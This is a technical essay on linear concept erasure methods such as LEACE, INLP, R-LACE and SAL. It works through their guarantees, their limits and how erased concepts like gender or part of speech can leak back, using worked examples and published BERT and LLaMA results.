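By the fourth statement, the erased representation linearly guards Z exactly when P sends every column of the covariance matrix of X and Z to zero. When Z is a yes-or-no concept coded as 0 or 1, the matrix has only one column, which here is (0.5, 0).

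Setting the first number to zero sends that column to (0, 0), so it meets the condition. Setting the second number to zero leaves the column unchanged, and Z remains perfectly readable. Setting both numbers to zero meets the condition but destroys everything else in the representation. Replacing the first number with five times the second also meets it, because the condition determines only what P must remove, not what P does with the rest. LEACE is the affine eraser that meets the condition while changing the representation least.

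For two classes, the column points in the same direction as δ, so if the eraser is a projection that removes only one direction, it must remove δ. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, draws the same conclusion. Removing a hand-picked direction will generally leave a gap between the class averages.

Switching a concept is also different from erasing it, because switching does not hide the concept from a linear reader. *MidSteer* (2026), a framework for steering generative models, requires zero covariance for erasure but a change in the covariance's sign for switching. On the four points, multiplying the first number by −1 would change the sign, and a linear reader that reversed the original rule would still be right every time.

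### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem covers affine predictors, convex losses, one labelled concept and the distribution on which the averages are equal. The guarantee can fail if any of these conditions is relaxed.

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, show that guarding against a predictor that can multiply together up to N of the numbers in X, including a number by itself, requires the average of every such product to be the same in every class. Linear guardedness is the case N = 1. On the erased points, the average of x₂² is 1 for Z = 0 and 9 for Z = 1, so a quadratic predictor can still recover the concept. Equal means remove all information about the concept only in special cases, such as when X is normally distributed in each class with the same covariance matrix, which makes the two distributions identical. The four points don't meet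 this condition because their second number is more spread out for Z = 1.

The guarantee also applies only to the labels, not to the concept they are meant to capture. In the biographies dataset, the gender label is what De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred from the pronouns. Erasing a label need not erase other properties that correlate with it. On the erased points, for example, a linear probe can still predict whether the second number is positive.

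The guarantee also depends on how the label is coded. *LEACE* applies to numerical concepts too, such as age, but the guarantee then covers only squared error. Suppose that people aged 20, 40 and 60 are equally common, and that X is 0 for 40-year-olds and 1 for everyone else. X has zero covariance with age in years, so no linear predictor of age from X has a lower expected squared error than always guessing 40. But X still identifies every 40-year-old. If the developer had coded the ages as three classes, the unequal class averages of X (1, 0 and 1) would have made the failure obvious.

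The condition does not depend on how common each class is. If Z = 1 becomes ten times as frequent and nothing else changes, the class averages stay equal and X still guards Z. But a change in the mix of inputs within a class can break it. If input D becomes twice as common as input C, the average of x₂ for Z = 1 rises from 0 to 1, and a linear probe can use the difference. In practice, developers estimate the averages from a finite sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee then holds on that sample but not automatically on new data.

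### Why a probe can still beat chance

Convexity is the easiest of these restrictions to overlook, because people usually report a probe's accuracy rather than its loss. On the erased points, as in case B, a single cut-off, "Z = 1 if x₂ is above 2", gets three of the four inputs right. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore define an accuracy-based kind of guardedness, which limits how far the best classifier in the family can exceed the accuracy of the best constant guess. Here the excess is 25 percentage points, even though linear guardedness holds exactly.

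The same rule shows that "statistical parity" has a narrower meaning in the theorem than in fairness research, where it usually means that groups receive positive decisions at equal rates. The rule gives both groups the same average score, but it gives a positive decision to half of the inputs with Z = 1 and to none of those with Z = 0.

Ravfogel and colleagues explain why a guarantee about loss is not a guarantee about accuracy by imagining a linear model that always gives the right answer a probability just above one half. Its accuracy is perfect, but its log loss is almost as high as that of a coin toss. They are right that the two measures can diverge, but this example does not work for ordinary logistic regression. Multiplying the model's weights and constant by a large number would push the probability of each right answer close to one and the loss close to zero, so the data would not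 be guarded.

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives a better example. Two classes are equally common, and the representation is a single number. In the positive class, a small fraction ν of the points lie at −1 and the rest at a small positive value M. The negative class is the mirror image, with a fraction ν at 1 and the rest at −M. The rule "positive if above zero" is wrong only for the fraction ν. But the paper shows that as M shrinks towards zero, minimising any of the usual convex losses leads to the opposite rule, which gets nearly everything wrong when ν is small. This happens because convex losses give the few distant points much more weight than accuracy does.

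The switch between the two rules happens where the class averages are equal, at M = ν/(1 − ν). With ν = 1%, this is 1/99. The representation then linearly guards the class exactly, but a single cut-off at zero is still right 99% of the time. So linear guardedness sets no limit below 100% on the accuracy of a threshold.

Ranking scores can fail in the same way. AUROC, the usual ranking score and the kind of detection score Samanta and colleagues used, is 0.99², or about 0.98, in this example, with ties counted as half. A useless score would get 0.5. Even squared error can mislead when applied to the probabilities from a logistic model, because it is not convex in the linear score fed into the sigmoid. With a very steep sigmoid, the average squared error here is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a constant guess.

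How easily a reader could exploit this depends on the number of dimensions. With one dimension, the reader can easily try every cut-off. With thousands, the reader must also search for a good direction, and Ben-David and colleagues note that finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in general. This is why people minimise a convex loss instead. The theorem blocks this usual way of finding a linear rule, but it does not show that no accurate rule exists.

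The choice of convex loss also affects a probe's measured accuracy. Log loss is strictly convex, so logistic regression trained to its optimum on the guarded data gives every input the same score. He and colleagues point out that its AUROC on those data is then exactly 0.5 by construction, so this result is no evidence of how well the erasure will work elsewhere. Support vector machines use hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yη), where η is the predictor's score and y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. Hinge loss is convex but has straight sections, so different predictors can tie for the lowest loss. On the erased points, the best constant guess has a hinge loss of 1. The predictor η = 0.1·x₂ − 0.2 also has a loss of 1, and its sign is right for three of the four inputs. Minimising hinge loss could therefore produce either predictor, giving an accuracy of 50% or 75% on the same perfectly guarded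 data.

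## Methods that achieve linear guardedness at least cost

Many affine erasers achieve linear guardedness, but they differ in how much other information they destroy. The usual measure of the damage is the mean squared change, the average squared distance between a representation before and after erasure.

A small example shows how the main methods compare. Let S and N be independent numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The concept Z is 1 if S is positive and 0 otherwise, and N is unrelated information that we would like to keep. The representation X has two coordinates, x₁ = S + N and x₂ = N, so its covariance matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. Only x₁ varies with the concept, and Cov(X, Z) is (0.4, 0) after rounding.

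| Eraser | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Accuracy of the best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 0 | 100% |
| INLP, one round | ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2) | 0.5 | 65% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% |
| R-LACE, SAL, mean projection | (0, x₂) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 1 | 50% |

### INLP: removing one classifier at a time

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is the method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out*. It repeats three steps:

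1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z. Its score is w·x plus a constant.
2. Remove the component of every representation along w, which replaces x with x − (w·x / w·w)w. The classifier now gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and stop when it does no better than guessing the most common class.

In the example, the best classifier has weights (1, −1) and checks whether x₁ − x₂ is positive, because this difference equals S. Removing the direction (1, −1) leaves both numbers equal to S/2 + N, which still depends on S, so a second classifier is right 65% of the time. Removing the second classifier's direction as well leaves nothing, so N is also lost.

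INLP removes the direction the classifier uses, while the theorem requires removing the direction of Cov(X, Z). The classifier gives x₂ a negative weight even though x₂ is unrelated to the concept, because subtracting x₂ cancels the N in x₁. For least-squares regression, the weights are Cov(X)⁻¹Cov(X, Z), which generally point in a different direction from Cov(X, Z) when the components of X are correlated.

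Real representations have many correlated numbers, so INLP needs many rounds. For the biographies dataset, INLP's inventors trained 300 linear classifiers in turn on vectors of 768 numbers from BERT, a language model that researchers often use to turn text into vectors. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### R-LACE: a game between an eraser and a classifier

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) look for the projection that leaves the best linear predictor of the concept with the highest loss. They frame this as a game between two players. One chooses a linear predictor to minimise the loss, and the other tries to maximise that loss by choosing an orthogonal projection, which removes k directions and moves each point to the nearest point in the remaining space.

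When the loss is squared error and the concept is a single number, the game has an exact solution, which is to remove the direction of Cov(X, Z) from the representation. A linear regression can then no longer use the representation to predict Z. In the example, this means setting x₁ to zero.

"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" gives no closed-form solution for classification and instead proposes an approximation called R-LACE. R-LACE alternates between improving the classifier and the projection by small gradient steps. Because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix, the method allows any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have the right sum. It moves the matrix back into this set after each step.

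*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* argues that this turns the problem into a convex–concave game, which is generally well behaved. That seems wrong, because the projection enters the loss only through the classifier's score, so a convex loss is also convex in the projection. The eraser maximises the loss, so it would need the loss to be concave in the projection. R-LACE therefore has no guarantee of finding the best projection.

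It worked well in practice, though. The researchers first compressed BERT's vectors for the biographies to 300 numbers, and then compared the two methods:

| | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% |

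Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. Removing one well-chosen direction was as effective as about a hundred rounds of INLP, and it lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 7.2.

An older approach is to train BERT itself against a gender classifier. In one test, that classifier ended up close to guessing, but a new linear classifier trained afterwards on the same representations was right 99% of the time. Training against one classifier can make that classifier fail without removing the information, and PARS carries the same risk.

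### Mean projection and SAL: removing the covariance directly

For a yes-or-no concept, the game is unnecessary because the direction to remove is the difference between the class averages. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed this method, which they called mean projection, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. On word vectors, one projection stopped a linear classifier from predicting gender, while INLP needed 10 to 15.

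Haghighatkhah and colleagues also found that some effects of INLP don't come from erasing the concept. After INLP, similarities between word vectors matched human ratings better, with a correlation of 0.489 instead of 0.373, while mean projection left the correlation at 0.373. The same improvement appeared when they followed mean projection with projections along random directions, so it did not come from removing gender.

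They also propose replacing each class average with a Tukey median, because equal averages give no guarantee about accuracy. A Tukey median is a point chosen so that every half-space containing it also contains many points of the class. After projecting out the difference between the two medians, every linear classifier must make at least n/(d + 1) mistakes, where n is the size of the smaller class and d is the number of dimensions. With 7,500 words in each class and 300 dimensions, this guarantees only 25 mistakes in 15,000. They prove that no single projection can guarantee a much better rate in the worst case. Tukey medians also take a great deal of computation in high dimensions, so they recommend mean projection.

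*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL), which handles concepts with many values. SAL applies a singular value decomposition to Cov(X, Z). This finds the direction in X that covaries most with some direction in Z, then the next strongest at right angles to it, and so on. SAL projects out the top k directions. Shao and colleagues choose k by setting a threshold for how weak a direction can be, relative to the first, and still be removed.

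*LEACE* proves that SAL achieves linear guardedness if it removes every direction with nonzero covariance. A yes-or-no concept has only one such direction, and SAL is then the same as mean projection. Yet when Shao and colleagues tested SAL on gender in word vectors, removing the first direction did not reduce a linear classifier's accuracy, and removing the second brought it down to 50.2%. This is probably because the vectors were not centred. The SAL formula averages the products of X and Z without subtracting the means, so on uncentred data its top direction can mostly reflect the overall average of the vectors instead of gender.

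### LEACE: whiten, project, unwhiten

All the methods so far use orthogonal projections. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, drops this restriction. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X]).

W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of Cov(X). Multiplying X by W makes the numbers in X uncorrelated, each with variance 1. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of W·Cov(X, Z), which contains the directions in which the whitened representation covaries with the concept. W⁺ undoes the whitening. If some numbers in X are exact linear combinations of others, Cov(X) has no inverse, so LEACE uses a pseudoinverse.

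In the example, W is [[2, −1], [−1, 3]]/√5. The point (3, 1), for which S = 2 and N = 1, goes through three steps:

1. Whitening moves it to (2.24, 0).
2. The concept direction in the whitened space is (2, −1)/√5, and the point's component along it is 2, which is the value of S. Removing it leaves (0.45, 0.89).
3. Unwhitening moves the result to (1, 1).

The same steps take every point (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). For a yes-or-no concept, the whole calculation simplifies. Write c for Cov(X, Z) and w for the least-squares weights Cov(X)⁻¹c. Then

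r(x) = x − [w·(x − E[X]) / w·c] c.

LEACE measures how much of the concept is present along w, the direction INLP uses, and subtracts it along c, the direction mean projection uses. Here w is proportional to (1, −1) and c to (1, 0), so LEACE subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The two directions differ, so points do not move at right angles to the line they land on. Such a projection is called oblique.

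This is the smallest change that removes the covariance with the concept. x₂ already has no covariance with the concept, so it stays unchanged. A linear replacement for x₁ has the form a·x₁ + b·x₂, and its covariance with the concept is 0.4a, so a must be zero. The best b is the one that predicts x₁ from x₂ with the least squared error. It equals their covariance divided by the variance of x₂, which is 1. The average squared error is then 1, the variance of S. Mean projection corresponds to b = 0, and its error is 2, the whole variance of x₁.

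The general proof also treats each coordinate of the representation as a separate least-squares problem, whose solution is the closest approximation that has no covariance with Z. Because the problems are separate, their relative importance does not matter. LEACE would still be the best affine eraser if an error in x₁ counted a hundred times as much as an error in x₂. *LEACE* proves that the method is the best affine eraser under every distance measure that comes from an inner product.

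This optimality concerns squared distance, not accuracy on any particular later task, though SPLINCE adds a constraint to protect a chosen task. It also holds only among erasers that are applied without the concept label. If the label is available for every input, a variant called Oracle LEACE subtracts the part of X that the label predicts. In the example, it would lower x₁ by 0.8 when Z = 1 and raise it by 0.8 when Z = 0, a mean squared change of only 0.64.

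Oblique projections also have a drawback: they can lengthen a vector. LEACE takes (0, 1) to (1, 1), whereas an orthogonal projection never increases length. When the LEACE team applied it at every layer of a language model, a procedure called concept scrubbing, the vectors at some layers grew until the model's outputs were no longer valid numbers. The team fixed this by blending LEACE's matrix with SAL's. Any weighted average of two matrices that send Cov(X, Z) to zero also sends it to zero, so the blend still guarantees linear guardedness.

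### Gender and profession in BERT

"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" tests its method by erasing gender from BERT's last-layer vectors for a dataset of biographies. Afterwards, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster.

The researchers also tested whether the profession classifier became fairer. Its true-positive-rate gap for a profession is the share of women in that profession whom it classifies correctly, minus the same share for men. To get one figure for all 28 professions, they squared the gaps, averaged them and took the square root.

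| | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, same profession classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, refitted profession classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

With the original classifier, erasure cut the gap by more than half. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors reversed about two thirds of that reduction and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Most of the fairness gain therefore came from disrupting a classifier that had learned to rely on gender, and a new classifier could use other features that lead to different results for men and women.

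This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns average scores across all women and all men in the data, while the gap compares success rates within one profession.

INLP did better on this measure in its own paper, where the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095 even though the procedure retrains the profession classifier on the erased vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession, which targets differences within professions. They also removed far more directions and lost 5.7 points of accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the within-profession training and how much from removing more directions.

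A hiring-tool developer who will retrain the final classifier, or share the vectors with customers who train their own, should therefore measure the gap after retraining, because the figure of 0.084 applies only to the old classifier.

### Testing what a model uses

Researchers also use erasure to find out whether a model relies on a property that a probe can read. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, erases the property at one layer, runs the rest of the model and measures how much worse its predictions get. This works only if the eraser changes little else in the representation.

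The original experiments used INLP, and the LEACE paper repeats them with both methods, erasing 18 part-of-speech categories, such as noun and verb, from BERT's representations of words. INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions over 20 rounds, yet a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. After LEACE removed 17 dimensions, a linear classifier could no longer do so. LEACE never needs to remove more than 17 for 18 categories, because the weighted gaps between the class averages and the overall average sum to zero, so the other 17 gaps determine the last.

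Where BERT appears to use part of speech depends on the erasure method. INLP damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE caused only mild damage until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. The researchers conclude that BERT's use of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, although linear probes predict part of speech best at earlier layers.

Their reading is more plausible than the one based on INLP, which deleted almost half of the space. The control in this experiment, a random projection that removed 18 dimensions, is a fair comparison for LEACE but is little help in judging the effect of removing 360. Even with LEACE, some of the damage may come from losing information that correlates with part of speech, such as which words tend to come next.

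### Steering as a special case

Many developers remove unwanted behaviour from a generative model by steering, which means changing its internal vectors as it runs. The steering vector s is usually the average representation of inputs with the concept minus the average of those without it. To delete the concept, they replace each representation h with

h − (h·s)s.

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE. If X has mean zero and its components are uncorrelated with variance 1, whitening leaves it unchanged. LEACE then projects out the direction of Cov(X, Z), which for a yes-or-no concept is the direction of s.

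The proof also needs s to have length one, but the paper makes normalizing s optional in its definition. Without normalization, the formula can subtract too much. For example, with s = (2, 0), it would turn (1, 0) into (−3, 0), reversing the concept and tripling its strength.

Real representations rarely meet the other conditions. Steering with a vector of length one still achieves linear guardedness for a yes-or-no concept, because it removes the difference between the averages, but it is no longer the smallest edit. In the example, steering and mean projection both make a change of 2, while LEACE makes a change of 1. If the average of x₁ were 10 instead of 0, steering would remove that average too, and its change would be 102. LEACE subtracts the average first, so its change would still be 1.

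The paper's experiments suggest that the difference matters in practice, although its main tests concern switching one concept for another. Doubling the amount that steering or LEACE subtracts reverses the concept instead of deleting it. The researchers used this to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, and measured how much pictures of other subjects changed:

| | Cow | Pig | Dog | Legislator |
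|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 42.7 | 18.9 | 28.6 | 24.6 |
| LEACE, doubled | 25.2 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 28.2 |
| MidSteer | 23.9 | 12.4 | 20.7 | 27.2 |

The numbers are FID scores, which measure the difference between two sets of images, so lower is better. Accounting for covariance reduced the side effects on the three animals, but not on legislators. Steering and doubled LEACE also turned motorcycles into horses, because they swap in both directions. MidSteer avoids this by requiring only that the edited representation covary with "horse" as the original did with "motorcycle".

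### What the number of INLP rounds means

*Null It Out*, which introduced INLP, claims that the gender subspace of word vectors spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions, based on the method's slow progress. Other researchers have since used the number of rounds to measure how many dimensions a concept has.

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of rounds depends on the coordinates as well as the concept. The proof uses the same S and N as the example above, with x₁ = S + aN and x₂ = N. Changing a loses no information, since subtracting a·x₂ from x₁ recovers S. At a = 0, a least-squares version of INLP removes S in one round and leaves N untouched. For every other a, it takes two rounds, although removing one direction would always be enough. The result also holds if the regression penalizes large weights,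 as many probes do.

The gap can be larger. With a two-dimensional concept in an eight-dimensional representation, a similar procedure took two rounds in the original coordinates. Jin and colleagues tried 50 random mixtures of those coordinates at each of four strengths, and the procedure took eight rounds every time, deleting the entire representation. The number of rounds depends on whether the mixing stretches some directions more than others, so rotating the coordinates made no difference.

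The theorem assumes unlimited data and a procedure that stops only when the covariance is exactly zero. In practice, people stop when a probe's performance falls below some threshold, which can hide a small difference. What remains after the first round explains 13% of the variance in the label at a = 1, but only about 0.6% at a = 0.1, which is too little to exceed most thresholds.

One experiment tested a realistic threshold, using the training and stopping rule that Joseph and colleagues had used to count directions in video models. The concept was an angle, stored as two of the four numbers in a representation, with 4,000 examples. Without mixing, all 20 runs stopped after one round. With a = 1, every run continued for at least two rounds, and the average was 5.75 even though runs were cut off at eight. Each round removes two directions, but the rounds had started to overlap, so multiplying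 the average by two would give the concept 11.5 dimensions in a space that has only four.

A similar effect appeared in a real video model when its representations were used to detect whether a hand is touching an object. A linear classifier's detection score, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.822 before and after the coordinates were mixed. After ten rounds of erasure, it averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in the mixed ones. These tests used a few chosen mixtures of one model's vectors, so they illustrate the problem without showing how large it usually is.

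This affects only the meaning of the count, not INLP's ability to guard a concept. LEACE avoids the problem because whitening compensates for the stretching, so it removes the same information in any coordinates. The minimum number of directions a linear eraser must remove is the rank of Cov(X, Z), which is also the same in all coordinates and is at most the number of classes minus one.

The number of directions removed is weak evidence of how a model stores a concept. In their paper on R-LACE, Ravfogel and colleagues present the success of a single direction as evidence against the idea that gender needs many. But by the theorem on class averages, removing one direction is always enough to guard a yes-or-no concept against linear predictors under a convex loss, however intricately the model encodes it.

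## Later layers, subgroups and new data

Linear guardedness concerns a single linear prediction, averaged over the data used to fit the eraser. Most uses of a representation go beyond this, since the model's later layers process the edited vectors, a recipient may compare only patients with the same diagnosis, and new inputs keep arriving. The concept can reappear in any of these situations, even if no one trains a nonlinear probe.

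### What the final prediction can reveal

Suppose a developer erases gender from the vectors for a set of biographies and then trains a linear classifier to predict professions from them. Someone who sees only the predicted professions may still want to infer gender. If the vectors carried no information about gender, the predictions could not carry any either, because processing never adds mutual information (the data-processing inequality). This inequality does not hold for the part of the information that a linear model can use, since processing can turn unusable information into usable information.

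Ravfogel and colleagues studied this problem for log-linear models, which compute linear scores and convert them to probabilities with a sigmoid or softmax. A representation is log-linearly guarded if no such model can predict the concept from it with noticeably lower log loss than a constant guess.

If there are only two possible predictions, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", the predictions provably reveal no more about gender than the vectors do. The proof uses a simplified family of models whose probabilities take only two values, say 90% and 10%, depending on which side of a cut-off the score falls. The predicted profession is then a single bit. A second model that guesses gender from that bit can only keep it, flip it or ignore it, and none of these does better than a single cut-off on the original vector.

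The simplification is a strong assumption. If a model can only output 90% or 10%, its log loss depends only on how many mistakes it makes. The theorem therefore assumes that no linear cut-off is more accurate than a constant guess, which linear guardedness does not guarantee. On the four erased points from earlier, the cut-off "x₂ above 2" gives a "yes" only when Z = 1, so a "yes" reveals Z.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that if two groups are of equal size and no cut-off is more than ε better than guessing, the groups' rates of "yes" differ by at most 2ε. The example reaches this limit, with an ε of 25 percentage points and "yes" rates of 50% and 0%.

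With more than two possible predictions, the concept can leak completely. Their construction uses four points and four labels. The weights for the labels are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), so each label gets its highest score in one quadrant:

| X | Z | Scores for labels 1 to 4 | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0, 2, 0, −2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −2, 0, 2, 0 | 3 |
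| (1, −1) | 0 | 0, −2, 0, 2 | 4 |

Both classes have an average of (0, 0), so X linearly guards Z. The four scores also average zero in both classes, because they are linear in X. But picking the highest score is not linear. A second linear classifier that takes only the predicted label as input can predict Z correctly every time by giving a positive weight to labels 1 and 3 and a negative weight to labels 2 and 4. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, this works whenever linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of Z.

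After a concept is erased, a final linear layer cannot bring it back in the classifier's scores, but the label chosen from those scores can still reveal it. Earlier work on erasure had assumed that a final linear layer could not bring a concept back. In the biographies example, erasing gender makes the average score for each of the 28 occupations the same for men and women, but the predicted occupations may still reveal gender.

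To see how much leaks in practice, Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors with R-LACE. They first trained classifiers on 15 random pairs of professions, and the predictions revealed very little about gender. Classifiers trained to reveal gender through two labels revealed somewhat more, but still less than the original vectors. With four to eight labels, they recovered almost all the information about gender. These labels did not stand for professions, so the experiment shows how much a multiclass classifier could leak but doesn't measure how much an ordinary profession classifier leaks. Training one classifier on another's predictions also amounts to training a small neural network.

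### Erasing the concept at every layer

If an eraser acts in the middle of a network, the layers after it can transform the erased representation in many more ways than a final classifier could. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on all the later ones. After erasure from one of the first seven layers, these probes lost only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points of accuracy. However, the erasure method, INLP, can leave some part-of-speech information readable even to a linear probe, so the later layers may have recovered only what INLP missed.

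*On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), a study of speech recognition, avoids this difficulty. The researchers erased the speaker's gender from the input of every layer and trained linear probes on each layer's input and output. The probes on the inputs did little better than guessing, but most layers made gender linearly detectable again in their outputs. A nonlinear probe found traces of gender in the erased inputs, especially in the early layers, which helps explain how the layers could recover it.

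The last two layers did not restore the removed gender information. The researchers argue that any nonlinear trace of gender in the final layer's output is lost because every later operation is linear. The four-label example shows a gap in this argument, since choosing the highest-scoring output is not linear.

*LEACE* introduced concept scrubbing, which erases a concept from the input of every layer in order. The procedure fits a LEACE eraser to the first layer's input, applies it, and runs the edited vectors through the layer. It then fits the next eraser to the result and continues through the last layer. A layer can still reconstruct the concept internally, but scrubbing removes whatever has become linearly readable before the next layer begins.

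It would be simpler to run the unedited model once, fit all the erasers to its vectors and then switch them on together. This can fail because each eraser changes the vectors that later erasers receive. For example, take the four original points from earlier, with x₁ = −1 when Z = 0 and x₁ = 1 when Z = 1. Suppose the first eraser sets x₁ to zero and the next layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, |x₂|):

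| Vectors after this layer | Average for Z = 0 | Average for Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| First eraser only | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Second eraser fitted to the unedited model | (0.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 2.5) |
| Second eraser fitted after the first | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

In the unedited model, the averages differ along (1, 1), so a second eraser fitted to that model removes that direction. Once the first eraser is active, the averages differ along (0, 1) instead. Removing (1, 1) then leaves a difference between them, and Z is still perfectly readable. Fitting the erasers in order, the second with the first one active, removes this difference.

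Fitting in order takes more storage or more computation. In the LEACE experiments, storing the vectors for every token between layers took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them each time would save space, but the amount of computation would grow with the square of the number of layers.

### Did scrubbing remove only part of speech?

The LEACE team scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, using labels from an automatic tagger. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and measured the effect on another 4.2 million. They report it in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text (roughly one English letter) using the model's predictions. Lower values are better.

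| | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

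The last column is a baseline that ignores context and predicts each token only from how common it is. The LEACE paper presents the results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech.

For Pythia 12B, at least, missing information can't be the whole explanation. Its score of 3.20 is worse than the 2.66 that a predictor can reach without any knowledge of the context, and a predictor that makes good use of whatever information is left should never do worse than this baseline. The scrubbed model's predictions were misleading rather than just vague, probably because its layers received vectors unlike any they received in training. LEACE makes the smallest possible edit at each layer, but the effects of dozens of edits can still build up.

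The control does not rule this out. It removes as many random directions as LEACE removes part-of-speech directions, but a random direction in a vector with thousands of numbers usually carries little of the variation. Part-of-speech directions may carry far more, so LEACE may have changed the vectors much more than the control did. A fairer control would change the vectors by the same amount as LEACE. Retraining the model's last layer after scrubbing would also be a useful test. If Pythia 12B then dropped well below 2.66, much of the damage would have come from a mismatch between the edited vectors and a layer trained on the originals.

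The LEACE paper makes a similar argument about SAL, whose scores are worse for every model. The paper concludes that SAL damages other useful features, so using SAL alone would have exaggerated the importance of part of speech. LEACE could also exaggerate it, but by less. The LLaMA results are more convincing because their scores with LEACE stay well below the baseline, though they don't show how much of the increase is due to part of speech itself.

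Testing an ability that should not need the erased concept can reveal side effects. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) scrubbed syntax from translation models, then trained a linear classifier on the scrubbed vectors to translate individual content words from English to Japanese, which does not require syntax. The classifier's performance fell only slightly. This suggests that the vectors still contained the word meanings, but a newly trained classifier cannot show whether the model's own later layers could still use them.

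### People with the same diagnosis

Linear guardedness compares everyone who has the concept with everyone who does not, but a recipient may have more information than this comparison uses. Suppose a hospital shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, W, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, Z, because this reveals past treatment. Chest tubes treat collapsed lungs, so the two are associated. Say half the patients have a tube, and 75% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of patients without a tube.

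Let the original vector be (2W, Z). Its average is (1.5, 1) for patients with a tube and (0.5, 0) for the others, so the averages differ along (1, 1). LEACE removes that direction, and the only information left is the difference between the two numbers, 2W − Z:

| | No tube (Z = 0) | Tube (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung (W = 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Collapsed lung (W = 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Average for the column | 0.5 | 0.5 |

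The column averages are equal, so Z is linearly guarded. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the remaining number is always exactly 1 lower for those with a tube. Anyone who knows W can get Z by subtracting that number from 2W. This is conditional leakage, meaning the representation contains information about Z beyond what W provides.

He and colleagues prove that an eraser cannot avoid this if it linearly guards Z over the whole population, W and Z are associated, and a linear classifier can still use the erased representation to predict W. Suppose some linear score had an average of g₀ without a collapsed lung and g₁ with one, whether or not the patient had a tube. With the percentages above, its averages would be:

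- for patients with a tube, g₀ + 0.75(g₁ − g₀)
- for patients without a tube, g₀ + 0.25(g₁ − g₀)

These differ by 0.5(g₁ − g₀). Linear guardedness over the whole population requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀ and the score's average cannot depend on the diagnosis. In general the factor 0.5 is β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0), and the same argument works whenever β is not zero. A useful linear score must therefore depend on Z within at least one diagnosis to cancel the difference created by the association between Z and the diagnosis.

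A similar proof covers full statistical independence. If a representation is independent of Z but still carries information about a variable W associated with Z, anyone who knows W can learn something about Z from the representation.

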